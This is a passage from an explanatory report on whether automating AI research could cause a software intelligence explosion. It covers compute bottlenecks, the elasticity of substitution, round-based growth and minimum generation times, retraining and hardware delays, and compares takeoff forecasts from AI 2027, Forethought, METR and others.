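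Many computations in an AI training run have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes faster chips or some other technical advance. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. But AI systems doing research can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with AI could bring a large one-off rise in how many researchers can usefully work together.

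Progress after that depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, progress accelerates as the standard model predicts. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress accelerates less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may make growth faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, so returns to research effort above 1 would no longer guarantee acceleration. Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how fast the limit rises, and suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to see when adding agents stops helping.

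### Can labour replace experiments?

In the Cobb–Douglas function, enough labour can produce any research speed on a fixed stock of chips, although each further gain takes more labour than the last. Many economists would instead expect a maximum speed. Whether there is one depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. σ is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas function and 0 when the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. For any value below 1, the stock of chips sets a maximum research speed, however much labour is added.

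The table gives the speed of software research, compared with today's, when the chips stay fixed and labour and compute start out equally important.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | no limit |

A labour multiplier of ten speeds up AI progress by a factor of about 2 to 5, unless σ is close to zero. The disagreement becomes important at multipliers of a thousand or more, which a laboratory might reach with full automation.

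Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. They did, which led to a σ estimate of 2.58.

That calculation treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in every year. In the other version of the model, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The largest models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computing itself got cheaper. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean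 that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The result with σ above 1 makes a software intelligence explosion plausible. If σ is below 1, as in the other result, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

Their data cannot show which version is right. They have 27 observations, one per company per year. They had no record of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Even the 2024 ratio seems to depend on what counts as an experiment, since another estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its R&D compute for experiments that year. The first version has a problem too, because if only the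 amount of compute mattered, allowing for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate of σ, but it changed it completely.

Tom Davidson had answered the general objection a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics had taken their estimates of σ from other industries. The estimate for US manufacturing, about 0.7, would limit software progress to roughly six times today's pace. Davidson replied that such studies often cover only about a twofold variation in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods, because businesses find new ways to use the labour they have, whereas fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory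 in days or weeks.

Davidson also argued that the scarce input is experiments, not chips, and that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, and that better software does not reduce the compute these need. But according to Davidson, the number of such experiments the world could run fell significantly over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithms still kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero, since if σ were zero, extra staff could not have made up for the missing experiments. It does not help much in choosing between 0.7 and 1.

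Davidson thought σ was most likely between about 0.83 and 1, a range in which compute limits would barely affect the early stages of an explosion. Allowing for those limits, he gave a 10–40% chance that better software could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in under a year without more hardware.

### Does the speedup sustain itself?

Limited chips also make it harder for acceleration to continue without growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training compute. In the Cobb–Douglas case, Whitfill and Wu's condition amounts to multiplying the returns to research effort, r, by the exponent on labour. If labour and compute matter equally, this lowers Chan and colleagues' central estimate of r from 1.39 to about 0.7, well below the 1 needed for this kind of acceleration. Davidson is more optimistic and judges the returns "comfortably good enough" if compute imposes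 no hard limit.

Cunningham and colleagues use a threshold of a 15% productivity gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. To compare Anthropic with this threshold, they spread the fourfold productivity gain reported by its staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives 9% per point. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures only staff productivity, which is one part of research. If research speed grows with the square root of labour, the gain is about 4% per point. However, they expect the gain per point to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

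Cunningham and colleagues also describe how acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose a training method has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that stage's compute to zero, the whole process would still need half as much compute as before, so efficiency would only double. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the software instead of the staff. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

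*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in software and other fields. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

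## How short can one round of AI improvement become?

An improvement to AI software usually makes automated researchers more productive only after the laboratory has trained a new model, tested it and deployed it. If a laboratory discovers a better training method on a Monday, its AI researchers are no more capable on Tuesday, because they still run on the old model. The growth models described so far omit this delay. They treat research as a continuous flow, in which every improvement immediately raises the researchers' productivity.

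Ord uses "generation time" to mean the calendar time one round of this loop takes. The term comes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, where it means the average time one person, infection or fission takes to produce the next.

### Why training runs take months

Training runs take up much of the generation time for AI software. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that OpenAI spent 90 to 100 days training GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 per year since 2020.

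A company could do the same computation in half the time on twice as many chips, up to the point where too many steps have to wait for earlier ones. Companies choose long runs because more training on the same chips gives a better model. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older algorithms and chips. Suppose that a company wants the best model it can have by a fixed date, that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and that chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar. The effective compute of a run lasting L years is then proportional to

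L × 4.05^(−L)

where 4.05 is 3 × 1.35. This is largest when L is about 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate of the longest worthwhile run. On current trends, companies would reach that length around May 2027.

The best length for a training run depends on how fast research is going. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the same formula would give about 32 days, because a model that took months to train would be badly out of date when it was finished. Companies would therefore have a reason to shorten their runs as research sped up, but they would have to accept less training compute per model or buy more chips.

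Experiments close to the size of a full training run can take nearly as long as the run itself. A new model also needs testing, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that checking improvements may take more resources as systems advance. It adds that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

### Growth in rounds

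Ord's argument begins by replacing the continuous growth equation with one that proceeds in rounds. Let A_n be the capability of the AI after n rounds, and let f(A_n) be the gain that an AI of that capability produces in the next round:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every round takes three months, the laboratory has completed a finite number of rounds by any given date. Each round has added a finite amount, so capability is still finite, however fast f grows. If f(A) = A², A reaches infinity at a definite date in the continuous equation. With rounds of fixed length, the number of digits in A instead roughly doubles each round, so A eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity.

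If a round cannot be shorter than some minimum time, capability is finite at every date, even if rounds get shorter. This is because the laboratory can never do better than one whose rounds all take the minimum time, and that laboratory's capability is always finite.

To reach infinity by a finite date, the laboratory has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after Zeno's paradoxes. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … years meet it because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Their total passes ten years at the 12,367th round and keeps growing without limit.

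The gains must also add up to infinity, which Ord calls the boundlessness condition. Each gain can be smaller than the last, as long as capability eventually passes every finite level. By Ord's theorem, capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if both conditions hold, so even enormous gains are not enough if the rounds shrink too slowly.

Ord illustrates this with two loops, one with huge gains and slowly shrinking rounds, and one with tiny gains and rounds that shrink very slightly faster. The table shows both loops starting from a capability of 1, with a first round of one year.

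| | Huge gains | Tiny gains |
|---|---|---|
| Length of round n, in years | 1/n | 1/n^1.01 |
| Gain in round n | A is multiplied by 2^A | A rises by 1/n |
| A after four rounds (about two years) | a number with 620 digits | 3.1 |
| A after ten years | far too large to write out | about 11 |
| Date at which A becomes infinite | never | after 100.6 years |

Only the loop with tiny gains reaches infinity, but the other would seem far more abrupt to anyone living through the first decade. After a hundred years, the tiny-gains loop has a capability of only about 517, and it goes from there to infinity in the next seven months. Whether growth reaches infinity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it is over any period that matters to people.

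The theorem depends on generation time, which is easy to confuse with doubling time. If each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last, doubling times can shrink towards zero while every round still takes three months. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the long initial run that produces a base model) and for the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards the model for doing tasks well.

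Rounds also slow growth long before infinity matters. With Chan and colleagues' estimates and full automation, software quality would double nine times in about 17 months if every improvement took effect immediately. If the laboratory could upgrade its automated researchers only every three months, the same nine doublings would take about 27 months, and with upgrades every six months they would take about 36. Progress would still accelerate. With three-month rounds, software quality would rise by 40% in the first round and fivefold in the tenth.

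### What a minimum round length would allow

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI might redesign the software around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI could shorten all of these considerably, but each probably has some minimum.

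If each round multiplies capability by the same factor and the rounds stop getting shorter, growth becomes exponential. Ord finds this plausible and describes the phases it would produce. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at the speed of machine research. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches some ceiling.

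Suppose rounds start at 13 weeks and each is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 130 weeks. With a minimum of two weeks, rounds reach that minimum after the 18th, a little over two years from the start. The laboratory then completes 26 rounds a year, up from four at the start. If every round brings the same percentage gain, each calendar year then brings as much progress as six and a half years at the original pace.

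A minimum round length therefore rules out infinite growth but still allows years of progress in months. Ord makes the same point about a one-off speedup. If AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress, but the shape of the curve would not change. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Ord said that theory is often little help in determining whether an exponential doubles every week or every decade. He considers an intelligence explosion credible but unlikely.

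How short the rounds become also depends on how far AI can improve before progress stalls. Ord notes that an explosion could stall long before it reaches the limits of intelligence, because training data runs out or because the current type of chip or neural network can't be improved further. Discussions sometimes assume that only the limits of intelligence would end it. If progress stalls early enough, the rounds might never get close to their minimum length.

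### Would retraining stop the acceleration?

A common objection to a software intelligence explosion is that each new generation of AI must be trained from scratch, which takes months. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. When training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before software research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle of research and training twice as fast, the laboratory needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

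Retraining always adds one software doubling to the number needed to double the pace, so it matters more when acceleration is fast. On Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the pace doubles after about 2.6 software doublings. Retraining would raise that to 3.6, about 40% more.

This calculation assumes that the laboratory has been shortening its training runs as research sped up. Forethought also modelled a laboratory that automates research while its runs are still long, with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table gives the months until software quality in the model becomes infinite, which Forethought uses to mark the end of the explosion. (It expects real progress to hit some limit sooner.)

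| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

With 100-day runs, an explosion in under ten months requires extremely fast acceleration. But neither calculation includes a minimum training time, so neither applies once runs stop getting shorter. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could cause a much longer delay if companies cannot spread a run over enough chips. Companies have also not yet used better algorithms to shorten their runs. According to Epoch AI, runs grew longer while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, so the gains went into more capable models.

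Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* makes a similar argument about training data. An AI that invents a new technique has no examples of it to learn from, and generating them takes time. Forethought argues that since this applies about equally to each new technique, every step takes longer than it otherwise would but can still be faster than the one before. That holds if the delay shrinks along with the rest of the round. A delay of fixed length would hardly matter at first, but it would eventually set the minimum length of a round.

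A longer round may delay research by less than its full length, because work continues with the previous AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, took a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project and added a wait before each new AI could help with research. In the model, a 60-day wait for each new AI delayed superintelligence by 126 days in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

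### Improving AI without a new training run

Companies can also improve an existing model through post-training, which follows pretraining and takes much less time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen data, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Lorica attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

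Post-training has not removed the need for new base models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Ord also points out that much recent progress relied on reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on other tasks.

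More efficient pretraining would shorten the long training run. The AI company Magic reported in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese system, with about a fiftieth of the training compute. On the same chips, that reduction would cut a 100-day run to two days. Magic instead went on to use ten times as much compute to train a better model. A single efficiency gain also shortens the rounds only once, so researchers would have to keep finding new ones for the rounds to keep shrinking.

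AI agents can already find some ways to shorten small training runs by themselves. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, agents based on 18 leading models tried to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing about 41% of the gap to the human record on the first day. It took nearly eight more days to close another 41%.

Ord expects similar diminishing returns from scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. An agent could redesign its own scaffold repeatedly within minutes, and some of the changes would help. But Ord thinks the improvements would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same.

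### Chips and factories

Rounds of improvement take longer for hardware than for software. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares three feedback loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. It also estimates how likely each loop is to sustain accelerating progress by itself, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation.

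| Loop | Main delay | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a leading model | about 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to fit out factories and make enough new chips | about 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | about 80% |

They therefore think the loops with the longest delays are the most likely to accelerate. Software researchers have to keep finding new ideas, but robots that can build everything needed to make more robots would double output whenever their number doubled, even without better designs, as long as raw materials held out.

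A factory can start making a new chip design within weeks, but replacing the chips already in use takes much longer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months, based on how fast Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled. A company could equip its largest training runs sooner by giving them a bigger share of the new chips.

Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) cites interviews about how much AI could speed up chip design. The interviewees thought an AI designer working 100 times as fast as people might increase computing per dollar by 1.5 to 4 times in a year, which is two to four times the usual pace of hardware progress. Forethought expects chip production to speed up less at first because new factories take years to build.

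Even if AI automated software and chip research on the same day, it could complete several rounds of software improvement before the new chips arrived in quantity. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect any software explosion to come first. That explosion might also shorten the hardware delays, for example if AI found faster ways to build factories. If software progress levelled off before those delays shrank, the next acceleration would not begin until the new chips arrived.

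## How much calendar compression do forecasters expect?

Several forecasters have combined the labour speed-up, the difficulty of finding ideas and the length of training runs into one estimate of how much progress could fit into a calendar year. Their estimates range from a few years' worth to more than a century's, and some expect no runaway acceleration. The estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they count different kinds of year.

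### From human-only years to calendar months

In April 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, started the project with a median of 2027 for an intelligence explosion. By the time the scenario came out, his median was 2028, though he considered 2027 the single most likely year.

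*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which gives the arithmetic behind the scenario's last year, separates calendar time from effective research time more explicitly than any other forecast. It first estimates how many years a fixed human staff with a fixed stock of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help. These are effective research years, with the unaided staff as the reference. It then divides them by a progress multiplier, which here covers only software, to get calendar time.

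| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job, 30 times faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the best human AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
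| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, far better than any person | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher would take four years of human-only progress. The AI speedup multiplier rises from 5 to 25 over this step, growing by about 50% with each of those years of progress. The first year's progress therefore takes 2.0 calendar months, the second 1.3, the third 0.9 and the fourth 0.6, for a total of 4.8 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median is closer to four months because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do a top researcher's whole job.

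On the same arithmetic, the next 19 human-only years take 3.6 months and the last 95 take less than two months. In total, about 118 human-only years fit into roughly one calendar year. These estimates are very uncertain, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch for a second opinion, who expected the first step to take about six and a half months and the next one a year.

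### Where the numbers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland get the figure of 19 years by extrapolation. They guess that the field will have done about ten years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the median researcher at a leading company, and that matching the best one will take five more, a 50% increase in the total. They assume that getting from there to a superintelligent researcher takes two more increases of the same proportion, which raise the total from 15 years to 22.5 and then to about 34, a gain of 19. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

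The "118 years" is also less than it sounds. Between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence, cumulative research grows from 15 years to about 129, a little over three doublings. A fixed staff would need more than a century to do that much research, but a company that kept hiring people and buying chips, so that its cumulative research doubled every year, would need a little over three years.

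The multipliers come from small surveys and guesswork. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding goes about 100 times faster, then estimate how much this speeds up research when experiments still have to run on the same chips. One gain is that a company could use all its chips on its best project for a while, because they would no longer sit idle while the team wrote the next experiment. Gains of this kind multiply to 5.8, which they lower to 5. For the superhuman AI researcher, they try three methods, which give 417, 26 and 24, and trust the two that agree.

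The multiplier of 250 depends on estimates from eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked them how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than average. Research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent researcher is by definition two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. No experiment has tested whether steps above the human range would speed up research as much as steps within it.

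### The Amdahl's law objection

A multiplier in the hundreds requires AI to speed up nearly every part of research. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* calls this "pricing to perfection". Besides running experiments, a laboratory has to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and check for safety problems, and some of these jobs will be harder to automate than others. The essay argues that, in practice, Amdahl's law often starts to limit a system at speed-ups as small as twofold.

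Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection and answered that AI can make research better as well as faster. Suppose that carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI never speeds it up. Progress can still go four times as fast if AI picks experiments that yield four times as much information, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the gain at a factor of two. The essay responds that this treats progress as simply the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, and that good judgement about experiments will probably be one of the last skills AI acquires.

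In the comments, the critic conceded that the objection came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher, as defined, already does everything that a company's researchers and engineers do to improve its AI, so no slow human task remains to limit its speed. This answers the objection to the multiplier of 25, but it makes the estimate of how long the work would take humans alone more important. Getting from superhuman coding to such a demanding milestone could easily take them more than four years.

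The essay also complains that the forecast chains one guess to another, so its result deserves less confidence than any single step. This complaint has held up better. One of the *AI 2027* authors accepted in the same discussion that forecasts made this way probably share people's tendency to underestimate how long their own plans will take. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer to the forecast saying that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

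### How the forecast has changed and scored

That same month, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Model. With Lifland's settings, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. In the old timeline model, ideas in effect never got harder to find, and a programming error exaggerated how much intermediate systems help. Another year came from including the chips that experiments need, which the old model had left out.

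The later stages are also slower in the new model. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model, with median settings and only research taste improving, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. Companies in the new model can also keep adding chips, which makes up for some of the lost speed, and the model still gives a 38% chance that superintelligence follows the superhuman coder as quickly as in the old model's median forecast.

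By August 2026 the group had added the time to train each new model, which slowed the forecast a little more. It also judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Averages like this combine measures that differ widely. When an earlier scoring gave about 65%, a critic noticed that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of it, while AI's speed-up of research had reached only 17% of its predicted value. This was partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario. AI companies' revenue, however, later overtook the prediction.

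Estimates changed in November after METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) attributes a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Less than three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive settings, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. Other forecasters also underestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

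Lifland and colleagues all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028.

Kokotajlo's own median for that milestone was 2031 in December 2025, about the end of 2028 in August 2026, and 2027 in November. The longer forecast came mostly from corrections to the model, while METR's report was the largest influence on the latest one. Such forecasts are a useful record of the forecasters' reasoning, but their dates aren't very reliable, because fixing a formula or reading one report on one company can move them by years.

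### Three numbers and a simulation

Tom Davidson and a colleague, Houlden, avoid milestones. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) begins on the day when a company can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Three numbers mainly determine what happens next:

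- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves as soon as the AI researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.
- The returns to research effort, r, range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This r already allows for the shortage of chips.
- The distance to the limit is how far software can improve before no further gain is possible. The range is 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

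The forecasters assume that software quality has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is any gain worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. After an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. If r is 1.2, the next takes 3% less time. But r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, and progress then slows. With every parameter at its median, progress is never more than about a third faster than on the first day.

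Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with numbers drawn at random from these ranges. More than three years of AI progress happened within one year in about 60% of runs, and more than ten years did in about 20%. Within four months, the figures were about 40% and 10%. These are years of overall AI progress at recent rates. Software has supplied roughly half of that progress, so three years of overall progress require six years of software progress.

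The one-year results depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up. If the pace jumped on the first day and then stayed constant, fitting three years of progress into one would take at least a sixfold jump, and fitting in ten would take at least a twentyfold jump. Under Davidson and Houlden's range for the initial speed-up, the chances of jumps that large are 60% and 17%, nearly the same as in the full simulation. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. Without it, the chance of fitting three years into four months would be 21% instead of about 40%.

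The initial speed-up is also currently a matter of opinion. Davidson and Houlden based it partly on a survey of five researchers, whose direct estimates imply that software progress would be about 10 times as fast. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, the combined figure was 28 times. An economic formula gave 15 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because they expect weaker AI to have used up some of the easy gains by the time AI automates AI research.

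Their value for r starts at 1.4, an estimate from computer vision. They raise it to 4 to allow for greater capability and for improvements after pretraining, then lower it to 1.2 because chips stay fixed and ideas run out. Each adjustment is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the data are weak evidence on whether progress would accelerate at all. The limit is the least well supported of the three numbers because it depends on guesses about how much a learning system could improve on the human brain. The top of its range implies a ten-quadrillion-fold gain in training efficiency.

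Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures. It holds chips constant, which makes its estimates conservative, but it also leaves out every delay that people might impose, such as pausing to understand a new system or check it for safety. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, though that version also uses more optimistic inputs. They conclude that a year of AI progress could easily be three times as fast as today's and could possibly be ten times as fast, but will not be thirty times as fast without a new kind of AI. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the median in *AI 2027* at only about 20%.

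### A small survey of forecasters

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) relies on a pilot survey that METR (2025) ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They surveyed eight people with experience in AI forecasting or machine-learning research, and ten "superforecasters", generalists with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

The main question was whether, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements after pretraining were the most likely source of any speed-up.

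METR then asked how likely a threefold pace would be if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, to 20.5%. The groups seem to have disagreed mostly about whether AI would become that capable in time. Both still thought a threefold pace unlikely, and the experts went above 50% only on the stronger condition that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers.

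The survey had eighteen participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians are not very reliable. They also date from 2025, before any laboratory had reported a large speed-up. But they conflict less with Davidson and Houlden's 60% than they seem to, because the simulation assumes full automation and the survey's main question did not. Someone who accepted the 60% and thought there was a one-in-three chance of full automation coming early enough would estimate 20%.

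### If the acceleration compounds

By November 2026, forecasters could extrapolate from a measured speed-up. Cotra concluded that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The assumption is that better models will keep speeding up researchers, who will then produce better models sooner.

The amount of calendar compression depends heavily on whether the pace of research keeps doubling. Anthropic has just made as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in about two years at its old pace. If the pace only stays doubled, it will make roughly another two years' worth in the next twelve months. If the pace instead doubles again with every two years' worth of progress, as in Yudkowsky's halving series, the next two years' worth will take about six months, and infinitely many doublings will fit into one calendar year.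 The pace can keep doubling this way only if the gains from better AI outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the shortage of chips, and a single doubling is not enough to show that they will.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, while people who expect superintelligence to take longer mostly doubt what comes afterwards. An AI that excels at machine learning may still lack data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. METR's report does not address that question. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects automated research to compress enough progress into one year to overcome such obstacles, but allows until 2030 for AI to match the best experts in every field.

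The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that the loop can sustain itself. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger for that to happen. If each gain in AI led to a further gain only a fifth as large, an improvement of 10% would bring another 2%, then 0.4%, and so on, for a total of about 12.5%. Naam argues that steady progress already takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology. Cunningham and colleagues, using Anthropic's figures, had also found the loop too weak, but by a factor of only about two to four.

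In September, Naam also argued that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding six weeks later undermined that part of the case. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) assesses the rest by dividing the loop into three links. The link from better models to more research labour now looks much stronger than Davidson had thought. The link from labour to total research effort is at least strong enough to have doubled the pace, which rules out the view that a shortage of chips already makes extra labour nearly useless. But chips could still become the bottleneck later. The link from research effort back to better models looks slightly stronger than before.

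Davidson moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards. That also seems the right response to Naam. Anthropic was still adding staff and chips while its pace doubled, so the doubling does not show that the loop could sustain itself without such additions. But because of the doubling, any estimate of the loop's strength from before November needs redoing.

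### The forecasts side by side

This table mixes different kinds of years. Kokotajlo and Lifland count years of software work by a fixed human staff, while Forethought and METR count years of progress at the recent pace.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Implied compression |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder in March 2027, no added chips | About 118 human-only years in roughly one year (median) |
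| Forethought, August 2025 | AI does all AI research, no added chips | About 60% chance of more than 3 years in one, about 20% of more than 10 |
| METR pilot survey, August 2025 | None; then AI that beats people at month-long research projects | 6 years in 2 before 2029: 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters); then 20.5% and 18% |
| Naam, September 2026 | The loop stays 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself | Fast progress, no explosion |
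| Cotra, November 2026 | The acceleration at Anthropic compounds | Superintelligence within a year |

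## Is the acceleration already visible in measurements?

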